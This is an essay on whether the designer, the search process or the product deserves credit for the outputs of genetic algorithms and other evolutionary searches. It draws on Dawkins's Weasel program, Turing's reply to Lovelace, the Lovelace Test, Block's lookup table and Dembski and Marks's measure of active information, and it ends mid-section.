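# Who or what is responsible for the outputs of evolutionary search: the designer, the search process or the product itself

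## How an evolutionary search works and where its designer's choices enter

A genetic algorithm is a computer procedure that solves problems by a simplified form of evolution. It keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores each of them, copies the better ones with random changes, and repeats this over many rounds. It belongs to a wider family of search processes, which are automatic procedures that generate candidates, test them and use the results to generate more. John Holland developed genetic algorithms at the University of Michigan in the 1960s and 1970s. By 1995, when Mitchell surveyed the field in *Genetic Algorithms*, researchers had applied them to circuit layout, job scheduling, weather prediction and the writing of computer programs.

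The output of an evolutionary search is the candidate it delivers at the end, and the designer is the person or team who set the search up. An output can surprise its designer. In *Genetic Algorithms*, a popular article on his invention, Holland expected researchers to "breed" programs that solve problems even when nobody fully understands how the programs are built. People dispute whether the designer or the search made such a program, and the answer depends partly on how much the designer put in. The procedure has only a few steps, so we can check each one for the designer's contribution.

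### One run, step by step

Mitchell gives the example of a robot that must find its way from an entrance to an exit in no more than 100 moves. The designer first chooses a representation, which is a code for writing candidate solutions. In this example, two binary digits stand for each move (00 for backward, 01 for left, 10 for forward, 11 for right), so a string of 200 digits encodes a whole path. There are 2^200 such strings, about 1.6 × 10^60. The code determines what a run can find, so no run will produce a path of 101 moves or a robot with better wheels. A bad code can also ruin the search. Holland points out that random changes to the text of a program in FORTRAN, an early programming language, mostly produce text that is not a valid program.

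The designer next decides how many strings the starting population holds, and a random number generator usually fills them in. Some designers add a few solutions they already know are good. Eiben and Schoenauer, in *Evolutionary Computing*, are wary of this because a wrong bias at the start is worse than having none.

The fitness function is the rule that scores candidates. In the robot example, the computer has the robot follow a string's moves, then counts the steps from where it stops to the exit. The fewer steps remain, the higher the score. The designer writes this rule, and the computer applies it during the run. Eiben and Schoenauer observe that the fitness function is very often the only part of the algorithm that contains any information about the problem, which is why most arguments about the designer's share of responsibility eventually involve it.

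The computer then selects parents from the population. Under the "roulette-wheel" rule, a string's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its fitness. If three strings score 6, 3 and 1, the best has a 60 per cent chance at each draw and the worst has a 10 per cent chance. Under "tournament" selection, the computer draws a few strings at random and takes the best of them. The designer picks the rule and so decides how strongly the search favours higher-scoring strings. Which strings become parents depends on the scores and on chance.

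Recombination, or crossover, swaps parts of two parents. In Mitchell's example, the strings 10000100 and 11111111, cut after the third digit, give 10011111 and 11100100. Mutation flips single digits at random, so 00000100 might become 01000100. The designer sets the probability of each operation, and the random number generator determines where the cuts and flips fall. At a typical mutation probability of 0.001 per digit, mutation would leave about four in five of the robot's 200-digit strings unchanged. Designers have long disagreed over the value of crossover. Holland's school thought it essential, while the German engineers who invented a rival method in the same decade did not use it.

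The offspring replace the old population, which completes one generation, and the cycle starts again. The run ends when a stopping rule applies, usually a limit on computing time or a long stretch without improvement. According to Mitchell, a run normally lasts 50 to 500 generations or more. Two runs that differ only in their random numbers generally differ in detail and may end with different outputs.

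The designer can keep influencing the result after the first run begins. A genetic algorithm has many settings whose effects are hard to predict, and according to Eiben and Schoenauer most researchers tune them by trial, with dozens of runs for each combination. An engineer who needs one good design can also run the search many times and keep only the best result. In both cases a person rejects most of the outputs and tries again, selecting among runs much as the algorithm selects among candidates within a run.

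### The Weasel program

The best-known demonstration of the principle is simpler than the robot and comes from *Accumulating small change*, a chapter of *The Blind Watchmaker* (Dawkins, 1986). Dawkins asked how long a monkey at a typewriter would need to produce the line METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL from *Hamlet*. The line has 28 characters, and the typewriter has 27 keys, one for each letter and one for the space, so the chance of typing it correctly in one attempt is (1/27)^28, or about 1 in 10^40.

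His program started from 28 random characters, made many copies with occasional errors, kept the copy that most resembled the target, and bred the next generation from that copy alone, without crossover. The table below shows every tenth generation of his first run, with the number of characters that match the target in the last column.

| Generation | Phrase | Correct characters |
|---|---|---|
| Start | WDLDMNLT DTJBKWIRZREZLMQCO P | 3 |
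| Next | WDLTMNLT DTJBSWIRZREZLMQCO P | 4 |
| 10 | MDLDMNLS ITJISWHRZREZ MECS P | 11 |
| 20 | MELDINLS IT ISWPRKE Z WECSEL | 20 |
| 30 | METHINGS IT ISWLIKE B WECSEL | 24 |
| 40 | METHINKS IT IS LIKE I WEASEL | 27 |
| 43 | METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL | 28 |

The first round corrected one character, changing the K in fourteenth place to the S of IS. That was enough for the phrase to be selected, and the next round started from it. Repeating this over many rounds is called cumulative selection. The search is short because the 28 characters don't all have to come right at once. Two further runs took 64 and 41 generations. Dawkins estimated that the same computer would have needed about 10^30 years if it had drawn a fresh phrase at every attempt. The faster version of his program took 11 seconds.

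The Weasel program, though, is poor evidence about whether the designer or the search is responsible for the output. Its designer, Dawkins, chose the alphabet, the length, the mutation rate, the rule for picking a winner and the target phrase. The run determined only the starting phrase, the order in which the letters fell into place and the number of generations, so three runs reached the same phrase by different routes. Dawkins warned that the preset target is misleading, because selection among living things depends on whether they reproduce in the short term, not on how close they are to a distant ideal.

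### Searches without a fixed target

Designers who want something new cannot write the answer into the fitness function, because they do not know it. *Target?*, a post on The Panda's Thumb, a blog that defends evolutionary theory, calls precise targets a device for tutorials and describes a search without one. The task was to join five fixed points with the shortest network of straight lines, using up to four extra junctions. Each candidate was a string of 62 symbols that gave the number of junctions, their positions and which points to connect. The fitness function added up the lengths of the lines and gave a very bad score of 100,000 to any network that left out a fixed point.

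Over hundreds of runs, with about 2,000 candidates in each generation, the search settled on about a dozen networks. One shape and its mirror image accounted for 62 per cent of the runs. The shortest possible network, 1,212 units long, turned up about once in 200 runs, while a simpler one of 1,217 units turned up in 9 per cent. The designer had specified none of these shapes, and had hoped for the one that appeared most rarely. But he had decided that shorter networks were better and that a network could have no more than four extra junctions.

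A second case is the political scientist Robert Axelrod's search for strategies in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets three points, and if both defect, each gets one. If only one defects, the defector gets five and the other player gets nothing. Axelrod encoded strategies as strings of 70 symbols, which allows about 10^21 strategies, and started with a population of twenty. A strategy's fitness was its average score. Holland reports that the search soon found "tit for tat", which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, and which had won two earlier tournaments between programs written by people. The search then found a better strategy, which exploited opponents that kept cooperating despite defection and played tit for tat against the rest.

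Fitness functions range from those that contain the answer to those that only state a goal. In *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms*, the physicist and engineer Toffoli (2000) imagines a search for the design of a camera. A fitness function that only tests whether the device takes pictures would give every early candidate a score of zero, so selection could not favour any of them. The designer must instead reward intermediate stages (a lens, a shutter, a box that keeps out light) in a suitable order, which requires already knowing roughly what a camera looks like and how to build one. Toffoli argues this from principle, without an experiment. Some problems, such as the five-point network, do not need these staged rewards, because even a random network has a length, and a slightly shorter one is already slightly better. How much a designer must know therefore depends on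 the problem and cannot be inferred from the use of a genetic algorithm alone.

Toffoli also explains why even a search with no target phrase differs from evolution in the wild. An engineer's goal stays the same from the first generation to the last. A cheetah's ancestors only had to leave more offspring than their rivals, and stealth or a different metabolism might have served as well as speed. When a species changes, it also changes the conditions for its own members and for its neighbours. For example, once some trees grow taller, the others need more height to reach the light.

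### Other kinds of automated search

Genetic programming applies the same cycle of selection and variation to a population of computer programs. According to TalkOrigins, an archive of essays on evolution and creationism, it stores each program as a branching tree of operations and values, and makes new programs by altering a node or replacing one branch with another. The trees can grow, so the designer does not fix the size of the output in advance.

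Novelty search, which the computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced in 2008, also selects among a population, but it scores candidates on how different their behaviour is rather than on progress towards a goal. It compares each candidate's behaviour with that of the others and of an archive of earlier ones. In a maze, for example, a robot scores well if it ends up somewhere new, however far that is from the exit. The designer still has to decide which differences in behaviour count.

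Some searches keep no population. Hill climbing changes a single candidate at random and keeps the change if the score improves. Training a neural network by gradient descent also works on a single candidate, but it calculates each change instead of trying one at random. A neural network is a web of simple computing units whose connections have adjustable strengths, called weights. The designer picks the network's layout, the training data and a loss function L that measures error. The computer calculates how L would respond to a small change in each weight w, then reduces the error by replacing w with w − η × ∂L/∂w, where η is a step size set by the designer. Chance still affects the starting weights and the order of the data. Ordinary training does not choose among rival networks, so "selection" is a metaphor there, and conclusions about genetic algorithms that rest on selection do not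 automatically apply. Some researchers do breed populations of networks. Miikkulainen (2025), in *neuroevolution book*, announced a textbook on that approach, which he and his co-authors recommend for finding solutions that often elude human designers.

In the most recent kind of evolutionary search, a language model, which is a neural network trained on large amounts of text, proposes the variants. The system gives the model some of the best programs so far and prompts it for an improved version. A separate program tests the result, and the better versions stay in the pool. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is an example. Systems of this type still select among a population, although a simpler version can keep revising one program. Unlike a random flip of a digit, which contains no knowledge of the problem, a model's proposal draws on code and prose that many people wrote, and those people may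 have a claim on the output.

### Four questions in one

Someone who asks who made such an output may want to know what caused it, who deserves credit for it, whose purposes it serves, or whether it has a mind of its own. These questions can have different answers, as another of Dawkins's programs illustrates.

That program drew branching figures, which he called biomorphs, from nine numbers that acted as genes. It displayed a set of offspring, each with one gene changed by one step, and he chose by eye which of them should breed. He expected trees and hoped for weeping willows, or perhaps antlers. Within 29 generations he had shapes like insects. He had not planned the likeness, but he began to select for it as soon as he noticed it. He had also failed to save the genes, and when he tried to breed the same insects again, he took several wrong turns even with pictures of every stage in front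 of him.

The causes of the insect-like figures include his drawing rule, the random mutations and his own choices, and changing any of these would have changed the figures. It is harder to say who deserves credit. He wrote the program, made every figure symmetrical partly in the hope of getting animal shapes, and picked each parent. But if credit requires having had the design in mind beforehand, nobody deserves it for the first insect-like figure. There is little doubt that the pictures served his purposes, first his curiosity and later the argument of his book, and that their eight legs were of no use to the figures themselves. The figures consist of nine numbers and a drawing rule, which nobody thinks have a mind.

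Dawkins also planned to put the computer in his garden, so that real insects could select coloured biomorphs by bumping into the screen. The visits of bees would then replace his choices as a cause of the pictures, but the pictures would still serve his experiment. Few people would credit the bees with designing a flower, although they would be doing the selecting that he had done by eye.

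## The case for crediting the designer

The argument for crediting the designer goes back to Ada Lovelace's 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but nobody finished building. She wrote that it had "no pretensions" to originate anything and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". People would not necessarily know its results beforehand, because she expected it to carry out calculations too long to do by hand and thought it might produce numbers that nobody would otherwise have thought of obtaining. But these results would still follow from the orders people had given it. On Lovelace's view, an evolutionary search only carries out the designer's orders, which are the representation, the fitness function and the other settings.

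### Turing's replies

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) discussed Ada Lovelace's remark that the Analytical Engine could not originate anything. He accepted that she had no evidence of a machine that could, but denied that this set a limit on machines in general. The Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could imitate any other digital machine. If some digital machine can originate things, the Analytical Engine could have done so too.

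He then considered two variants of the objection. One is that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing asked who could be certain that their own original work was not the growth of a seed planted by teaching, or the effect of following well-known principles. His question also matters for credit. If an earlier contribution were enough to cancel the credit for a later one, teachers would deserve the credit for their pupils' discoveries.

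According to the other variant, a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing answered that machines often surprised him, usually because he had calculated too hastily what they would do. He expected critics to attribute these surprises to his own mind and give the machine no credit. He thought they were assuming that anyone who knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it, which would leave no merit in working out the consequences. A designer who writes a fitness function determines which candidates would score highest, but may still not know what they are. In the five-point network problem, the designer's rule determined which network was best, yet the search rarely found it.

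Turing also proposed a way to make a machine whose abilities nobody had written into it. He estimated that sixty programmers working steadily for fifty years might write a program that could pass for an adult in conversation, but he thought it would be quicker to write a simple "child machine" and educate it. The first version would probably learn badly, so the experimenter would try another and see whether it was better or worse. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can think of a change to correct it.

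Turing observed that the teacher of a learning machine would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it. He therefore found it strange to insist that a machine can only do what we know how to order it to do. But the experimenter he described contributes more than the designer of a typical genetic algorithm, who uses a formula to judge candidates and relies on chance for mutations. People can also deserve credit for things they do not understand. Breeders of dogs and wheat took credit for their varieties long before anyone knew what a gene was.

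### Marks's simulated prey

In *Machines with Minds?*, an excerpt from his 2022 book on the limits of computers, the engineer Robert Marks applies Lovelace's argument to an evolutionary search of his own. The US Office of Naval Research had contracted him and Ben Thompson of Penn State to evolve the behaviour of swarms. A swarm is easy to simulate once its members have rules to follow, but it is hard to work backwards from a desired behaviour to the rules that would produce it, so Marks and Thompson used an evolutionary search to find them.

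In one problem, predators called bullies chased prey called dweebs around a closed square room. The score was the time until the last dweeb died. The winning strategy surprised the researchers. It relied on a sacrifice that nothing in the code explicitly called for. One dweeb drew all the bullies after it and ran in circles around the room while the others huddled in a corner. When the bullies finally killed it, the survivors scattered in confusion until another dweeb took over the role.

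Marks nevertheless gives the program no credit for creativity. He and Thompson had programmed it to sort through strategies and choose the one that kept the swarm alive longest, and it did. In his 2018 article *Computers can develop creative solutions on their own!*, Marks adds that the sacrifice was "one of the possible solutions we had programmed" and that the algorithm had not arrived at it independently. He was replying to a collection of anecdotes about surprising digital evolution, which included a simulated six-legged bug that walked on its elbows when upside down. He points out that the bug's programmers had written a search for ways of walking and that the search produced them.

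He would change his mind if a program did something its programmers had not provided for. The bug would have to learn to jump a chasm one body length wide without being programmed to. The dweebs would have to start killing bullies, which the code did not allow.

### What the designer allows and what the designer makes

No program can meet Marks's standard. If a dweeb did kill a bully without a hardware failure, the code must have allowed it. People, too, can only do what their bodies and brains allow. We therefore learn nothing about this search in particular from its failure to meet the standard.

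The standard also relies on two meanings of "programmed". Marks and Thompson programmed the sacrifice in the sense that their code allowed it, but they did not choose it and write it down, as Dawkins did with the target phrase of the Weasel program. The maker of a typewriter also allows every novel that can be typed on it. Dawkins's imagined typewriter, with 27 keys, can produce the target phrase, which is a line from *Hamlet*, but Shakespeare gets the credit for that line.

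Marks could reply that he did more than a typewriter's maker, because he also wrote the rule that favoured the sacrifice over other strategies. This does give him a larger share in the result. But the organisers of an architecture competition also write rules that favour some entries over others, and nobody thinks they designed the winning building. Marks could then point out that a competition has entrants, whereas no other person took part in his search, so the credit must be his. But that follows only if somebody must deserve the credit, and perhaps nobody does if credit requires having the design in mind beforehand.

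The inference from "the designer allowed it" to "the designer made it" is more plausible when there are few possibilities and the designer has examined them all. An engineer who lets a program choose among three valves she has already tested has in effect approved each of them. In Mitchell's robot example, the designer allows 2^200 paths and cannot have considered more than a tiny fraction of them.

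Designers may also deserve blame for an output they merely allowed, even when allowing it would not be enough to earn them credit. Suppose a search for a cheap bridge produces one that collapses because the fitness function did not include wind. The designer never thought of that bridge, but may still be negligent for failing to rule it out and for building it without further checks.

### Deciding what counts as a good result

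Another argument for crediting the designer rests on the goal of the search. In *Conceptive Artificial Intelligence*, Kazakçı (2014) divides design into deciding what type of thing to make and finding a way to build one. When a program looks for a sequence of actions that leads to a given goal, someone has supplied that goal before the search begins. The type has therefore already been decided, and the program only finds a way to build an instance of it.

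Kazakçı gives the example of a genetic algorithm that reproduced the *Mona Lisa* with coloured polygons, reaching an approximation made of 39 polygons after 81,150 generations. Selection only measured how far each candidate was from the painting, so he attributes any intelligent act to Leonardo da Vinci. The biologist Jacques Monod had written that selection alone drew all the music of the living world out of noise. Kazakçı objects that a design effort had already determined what would count as "a nice noise". His objection may hold for searches that people set up, but Monod was writing about nature, where no person had chosen a goal.

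The *Mona Lisa* program has the same limitation as the Weasel program, because the designer put the complete target into the fitness function. Kazakçı also discusses a harder case, a system that Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson built in 2009 to find laws of nature in experimental data. It combined symbols such as + and sin into equations and compared them with recorded motions of pendulums and oscillators. To exclude trivial equations, the fitness function required the rates of change implied by an equation to match those in the data. The system found conservation laws and equations of motion without prior knowledge of physics. Kazakçı replies that the system found only regularities, which an expert who already knew the concepts could recognise as laws, and that it could not devise a new type of law to look for.

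This is a good reason to deny that the system conceived the project, but it does not follow that Schmidt and Lipson thought of each equation. Two of Kazakçı's other examples illustrate the difference. Leonardo imagined a human-powered flying machine, and centuries later a group from NASA and MIT built one, the *Daedalus*. Fermat also stated his last theorem several centuries before anyone proved it. We credit Leonardo with the idea of the machine and the engineers with the aircraft, and we do not credit Fermat with the modern proof. By the same reasoning, Marks and Thompson deserve credit for the idea of prolonging the swarm's life, but this leaves open who deserves credit for the sacrifice.

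Kazakçı does not think that people must always supply the type. He sketches a machine that would invent both new types of object and methods of building them, possibly by novelty search. He thinks the main difficulty would be choosing which new types were worth pursuing. If such a machine worked, his argument would no longer favour crediting its designer, who would have set it to invent things without deciding what they should be.

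### The Lovelace Test

Surprise is a weak reason for denying a designer credit, because a careless designer is surprised more often than a careful one. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci, in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, proposed a stricter criterion in 2001. They found Turing's point about surprise superficial. As Mind Matters (2020), a news site on artificial intelligence, reports their view, computers do unintended things because programmers are not clever or careful enough, or because hardware occasionally fails, and never because a computer has originated something. An artificial agent A, designed by H, passes their Lovelace Test if and only if it meets three conditions:

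1. A produces an output o.
2. A produces o by processes that it can repeat, and not through a fluke hardware error.
3. Neither H nor anyone with the same knowledge and resources can explain how A produced o.

The second condition excludes lucky accidents. *The Lovelace Test Responds*, a personal blog post by tra38 (2015), quotes an example from the original paper in which a factory robot mistakenly attaches a spare tyre to a car's bumper. Some designers like the result and see it as the beginning of a new kind of car. Bringsjord and colleagues would not credit the robot for this.

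An evolved output clearly meets the first condition. It usually meets the second as well, because most programs take their random numbers from a fixed formula, and a run that starts from the same number repeats exactly. The third condition concerns how A produced o. A designer who has recorded every score, parent and mutation can explain this by tracing the output back to the starting population, so the output fails the test. The designer may still not understand how the output itself works, as Holland expected of programs that people would breed, but that does not affect the third condition.

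The result may change if A is the evolved product instead of the search. Suppose a search produces a controller for a robot, and the controller makes the robot do something nobody can explain. Then o is the robot's behaviour, and the third condition may hold. But the test applies only if H designed A, so before using it we would have to settle whether anyone designed the evolved controller, which is the very question in dispute.

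### Predicting an output and explaining it

A person can be unable to predict an output yet able to explain it afterwards, or the reverse. Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer that took one sixteen-digit number and returned another. He defied anyone to predict the next output from earlier ones, although a person with the program could work through any output step by step. The teacher of his child machine, by contrast, would be able to predict some of its behaviour while knowing little of what went on inside.

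Marks failed to predict the sacrifice but could explain it. One dweeb occupied all the bullies while the others stayed alive, which raised the score. The trembling in the corner looked like fear but came from a rule that made each dweeb move as far as possible from the nearest bully. For Marks, such an explanation removes any suggestion that the program was creative. But a person can explain an output without having made it, just as a chess commentator can explain a winning combination that he would never have found himself.

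Failing the Lovelace Test therefore does not prove that the designer deserves the credit. tra38 raises this problem in discussing the misplaced tyre. The car's designers neither had the idea nor built the prototype, and if a bug caused the error, the programmers only made a mistake. If the robot deserves no credit either, nobody involved seems to deserve it.

Bringsjord applies the test more strictly than its three conditions require. In a 2020 conversation with Marks, transcribed in Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?*, he accepted that many learning systems are black boxes whose developers do not know how the systems reach their results. He still refused to count AlphaGo as passing, although it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with the help of a move that astonished experts. He considered Go an easy task in principle, because a known method would play it perfectly given enough time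 and energy. This in effect adds a condition about the difficulty of the task, which would exclude most uses of genetic algorithms. For example, a computer with unlimited time could score all 2^200 of the robot's paths and pick the best. Bringsjord said that a novel of the right sort would get his attention, provided the machine had not stored any of its passages in advance.

Riedl (2014) reports in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* the criticism that nothing can pass the original Lovelace Test, which requires that an agent's designer cannot explain its output. Critics argue that anyone with the resources to build an agent could explain what it produced, given enough time. Even if the agent learns, its designer can work out what data it would have needed to produce the output. The objection depends on reading "cannot explain" as "could not explain even with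 unlimited time". If it means "cannot explain at present", some outputs may pass, but only until their designers understand them, so whether a machine had originated something could depend on what its designer had found out so far.

Riedl's revised test does not depend on explanation. A human evaluator chooses a type of artefact and a set of constraints in ordinary language. The evaluator might ask for a love story in which aliens kidnap the boy and the girl rescues the world with the help of a talking cat. The agent passes if the evaluator is satisfied that the result is of the right type and meets every constraint. A referee rules out demands that would be unrealistic for an average person. To compare agents, each evaluator sets one constraint in the first challenge, two in the second and so on, until the agent fails. The agent's score is the average number of challenges it passes per evaluator,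 and no score is set as the threshold for intelligence.

An ordinary genetic algorithm could not take this test alone. Somebody would have to turn each request into a representation and a fitness function, work that Kazakçı considers the creative part. A system that did this work itself would remove that reason for crediting a person. But the evaluator sees only the artefact, so a machine could in principle satisfy every evaluator with answers that people had written in advance.

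### Block's lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block describes such a machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). People can type only finitely many conversations in an hour. Block imagines a large and clever team that lists all those in which one side's replies are sensible. To keep the replies convincing, the team might write them as his Aunt Bertha would. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and prints its second sentence. After the person's next remark, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences and continues in the same way.

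Block imagines a machine that picks its replies from a list written by its programmers and would answer sensibly for an hour, whatever anyone typed. He argues that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence it exhibits belongs to its programmers. If it makes a clever pun, one of them thought of that pun and put it in the list, and the others may praise that programmer's cleverness.

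Block argues that if people build a machine with general principles of learning and problem solving, its intelligence is its own rather than its programmers', just as ours would be our own even if our parents had produced it by enormously skilful efforts. He credits the programmers of the lookup table because they had thought of the very sentences it prints. By that standard, Marks's argument fails, because neither Marks nor Thompson had thought of the sacrifice.

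Now suppose that an automatic search fills the table, so nobody writes the conversations. The search varies strings of sentences, keeps those that pass a test for being sensible, and ends with the same table. The machine that uses the table works as before, so if Block was right about it, it still has the intelligence of a toaster. But his reason for crediting the programmers no longer applies, because none of them thought of the pun.

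How much credit the table's designers keep depends on who tests the candidate replies. If people read the candidates and keep the sensible ones, they recognise the pun without having invented it, much as Dawkins recognised his insects. If a program does the testing, it must be able to tell sensible replies from senseless ones at any point in any conversation of up to an hour. Anyone who had that program could use it to hold a slow conversation by generating replies at random until it accepted one. Most of the table's ability would then already be present in the testing program, so the credit would depend on where that program came from. Block's reply suggests that the program's intelligence is its own if its makers gave it general principles of language and reasoning. The intelligence is theirs if they filled it with verdicts they had reached one by one.

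Philosophers also dispute Block's verdict on the original machine. *Behaviorism and psychologism* attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* suggests that even a version covering a whole human life might have some intelligence, since it processes information, but adds that the laws of physics seem to rule out a table of that size. Even the one-hour version could not be built in practice. If an hour's typing comes to 10,000 characters, 27 keys allow about 10^14,314 strings of that length. Most are nonsense, but there would still be far too many sensible ones to store.

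A real search therefore has to produce something that is much smaller than a list of answers for every case and that works in cases nobody has listed. Marks's dweebs, for example, followed a few simple rules wherever the bullies were, and neither he nor Thompson had written out the positions or the moves.

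## The argument that the designer supplies the information

Marks did not write out the moves of his simulated prey, but he could still claim credit for them if he supplied the information the search needed to find them. He and William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher, tried to measure that information in *Conservation of Information in Search* (2009) by comparing a search with blind sampling, which draws candidates at random without using earlier results. They attribute any lasting advantage over blind sampling to knowledge of the problem that the programmer supplied.

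### Measuring the advantage in bits

Suppose blind sampling succeeds with probability p and the chosen search succeeds with probability q. The problem's difficulty is −log2 p bits with blind sampling and −log2 q bits with the search. The difference, log2(q/p), is the active information. One bit means the search is twice as likely to succeed as blind sampling, and ten bits mean it is about a thousand times as likely.

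Dembski and Marks give the example of a lock with five wheels, each numbered from 0 to 9. A thief who has time to try eight of the 100,000 combinations succeeds with probability 8/100,000, which is a difficulty of 13.6 bits. If he knows that every digit is even, only 3,125 combinations remain, so his chance rises to 8/3,125 and the difficulty falls to 8.6 bits. The knowledge therefore supplies 5 bits of active information, one for each wheel. Active information can also be negative if the thief's belief is wrong, because trying only even digits will never open a lock whose digits are all odd.

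For the Weasel program, p is 1/27^28, so the difficulty is 28 × log2 27, or about 133 bits. A run almost always reaches the phrase, so q is nearly 1 and the active information is also about 133 bits, the most this problem allows.

A small part of that figure comes from the number of phrases tried, because p is the chance of success in a single attempt. Even blind sampling gains about log2 Q bits from Q attempts. *A peer-reviewed article that supports ID . . . or something else*, a critical blog post from 2009, allows for this by comparing the roughly 10^40 attempts that blind typing would need with the 728 needed by one version of Dawkins's program, which gives about 124 bits. Because the gain is logarithmic, better hardware hardly helps a blind search. Doubling a computer's speed adds one bit, and running 1,024 computers side by side adds ten.

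Dembski and Marks treat the Weasel as a search that keeps each correct letter in place and redraws the others. The probability that all 28 letters are right after Q rounds is (1 − (26/27)^Q)^28, which is about 52 per cent after 100 rounds and 98 per cent after 200. Dawkins's own program could lose a correct letter, but both versions have the same advantage over blind sampling. They distinguish a phrase with 27 correct letters from one with none, whereas blind sampling counts both as failures. They can do this only because the fitness function contains the target, so in this case the designer did supply the information.

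A designer can also help a search without knowing the answer. Drawing letters at the rates they occur in English, instead of equally often, gains about 0.7 bits per character, or roughly 20 bits over a phrase as long as the Weasel's. The gain depends on how well those rates match the target. They would suit a search for a passage from *Gadsby*, a novel written without the letter E, less well.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

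The claim that a search needs such knowledge rests on the no-free-lunch theorems. David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known version in 1997. According to these theorems, any two searches that never test the same candidate twice perform equally well when averaged over every possible fitness function on a finite set of candidates.

If every possible fitness function counts equally, the scores of the candidates already tested carry no information about the rest. Suppose there are three candidates, A, B and C, each either good or bad, so that eight fitness functions are possible. If a search tests A and finds that it is good, four of the eight functions remain possible. B is good in two of them, and so is C. The result for A therefore gives no reason to test B before C, and no rule for choosing the next candidate can be better than any other. The same reasoning applies to larger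 sets of candidates.

For the Weasel's phrases, this means METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEM would be no more likely to score well than 28 random characters, so selecting it as a parent would achieve nothing. According to *Introduction to Evolutionary Informatics* (2017), a book by Dembski, Marks and a co-author, the result surprised researchers who had been running contests between algorithms. Winning a contest showed only that an algorithm suited the problem in that contest.

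Dembski and Marks accept that genetic algorithms succeed on many practical problems. In their view, people match the algorithm to the problem, often without noticing that they are using knowledge about it. For example, hill climbing works well when similar candidates have similar scores, and an engineer who chooses it for that reason has put a fact about the problem into the search. They argue that when a search produces an impressive result, either the problem was easier than it looked or somebody built in problem-specific information. They object to researchers who give the algorithm full credit, and ask them to publish the difficulty of the problem and the active information.

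### Searching for a good search

A designer who lacks the relevant knowledge might look for a suitable search by trial and error. Dembski and Marks (2010) argue in *The Search for a Search* that this is at least as hard as the original problem. They call the underlying principle the conservation of information.

The simplest version of the argument uses an average. Suppose that the available searches succeed, on average, with probability p, the same as blind sampling. Then at most a fraction p/q of them can succeed with probability q or more, because a larger fraction would push the average above p. Picking one of these good searches blindly therefore has a difficulty of at least log2(q/p) bits, which is the active information that a search with success probability q provides. *The Famine of Forte* (2016) states the result in terms of bits, with at most a fraction 2^−b of search strategies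 providing b bits or more. For the Weasel, at most about one strategy in 10^40 would find the phrase reliably, and picking one blindly would be as hard as typing the phrase blindly.

The theorem of Dembski and Marks implies that finding a good search takes even more information. Their grid has 16 squares and one target, so finding the target is a 4-bit problem. They describe a search as a division of probability among the squares. Suppose the designer wants a search that hits the target with a probability of at least 1/4, which is worth 2 bits. If every division of the probability is equally likely, their formula gives a chance of (3/4)^15, or about 1.3 per cent, of picking such a search. Finding the search is therefore a 6.2-bit problem, which is harder than finding the target square directly.

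Knowledge about searches helps only if it is accurate. In another of their examples, one search picks a square from the right-hand column and another picks from the bottom three rows. A designer who tosses a coin between the two succeeds with probability 1/6 if the target is in the bottom right corner, a gain of 1.4 bits. If it is in the bottom left corner, the probability is 1/24 and the designer loses about 0.6 bits.

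The same paper claims that unfounded assumptions make a search worse than blind sampling on average. *On a Remark by Robert J. Marks and William A. Dembski* (2012), a blog post, calls this surprising, because one would expect equal performance from a no-free-lunch theorem. Such a search is worse if one averages its active information, but not if one averages its chance of success. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and a search opens the left one with probability 3/4. Its average chance of success is 1/2, the same as for blind sampling. Its active information is +0.58 bits if the prize is on the left and −1 bit if it is on the right, an average of −0.21 bits.

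### The dispute over biological evolution

Dembski and Marks also use the argument against unguided biological evolution. Dembski has been a fellow of the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design, the view that living things owe some of their features to a designer. Nearly all biologists reject this view. When the 2009 paper appeared, Dembski presented it as support for intelligent design in *New Peer-Reviewed Pro-ID Article in Mainstream Math/Eng Literature* (2009). *Introduction to Evolutionary Informatics* claims that all current models of evolution need information from an external designer. Dembski was still applying conservation of information to the origin of living things in January 2026, according to ID the Future's *Applying Information Conservation to Biological Origins* (2026).

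The argument about engineering does not depend on the one about nature. An engineer's search certainly has a designer, but in biology the two sides dispute whether there is one. Someone could consistently hold that engineers supply the information in their searches and that nobody supplied any to living things. Most of the replies come from defenders of evolutionary theory, but several also apply to engineering.

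### Scores without solutions

In *Antievolutionary Objections to Evolutionary Computation*, Wesley Elsberry, who works in biology and computer science, goes through each part of a genetic algorithm and asks whether the designer could have put the solution there.

The procedures for copying, mutating and recombining strings are generic. People use the same software to schedule jobs in a workshop and to lay out pipelines in an oilfield, so its programmer cannot have put the answers to all these problems into it. The starting strings are usually random. The only other place where the designer could supply the answers is the fitness function, which returns just a number and does not specify which digits to change or which sections of the string to swap. To plan a drill's route over a circuit board, for example, the function only has to return the route's length. It works for any arrangement of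 holes and contains no description of a good route. Elsberry accepts that the Weasel program is an exception.

This is a good reply to the claim that the designer must have hidden the solution in the program. It is less effective against Dembski and Marks, because active information does not require a stored solution. The holes and the rule about length together determine which route is shortest, but the designer may still need the search to find it, as Turing's reply to Lovelace implies.

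### Thomas's networks

The physicist Dave Thomas wrote the five-point network program to test whether a genetic algorithm could succeed without a precise target. Mathematicians call this type of network task Steiner's problem. Thomas wrote on The Panda's Thumb that there are about 7 × 10^34 possible candidates. He did not include the number of junctions or the angles between lines in his fitness function.

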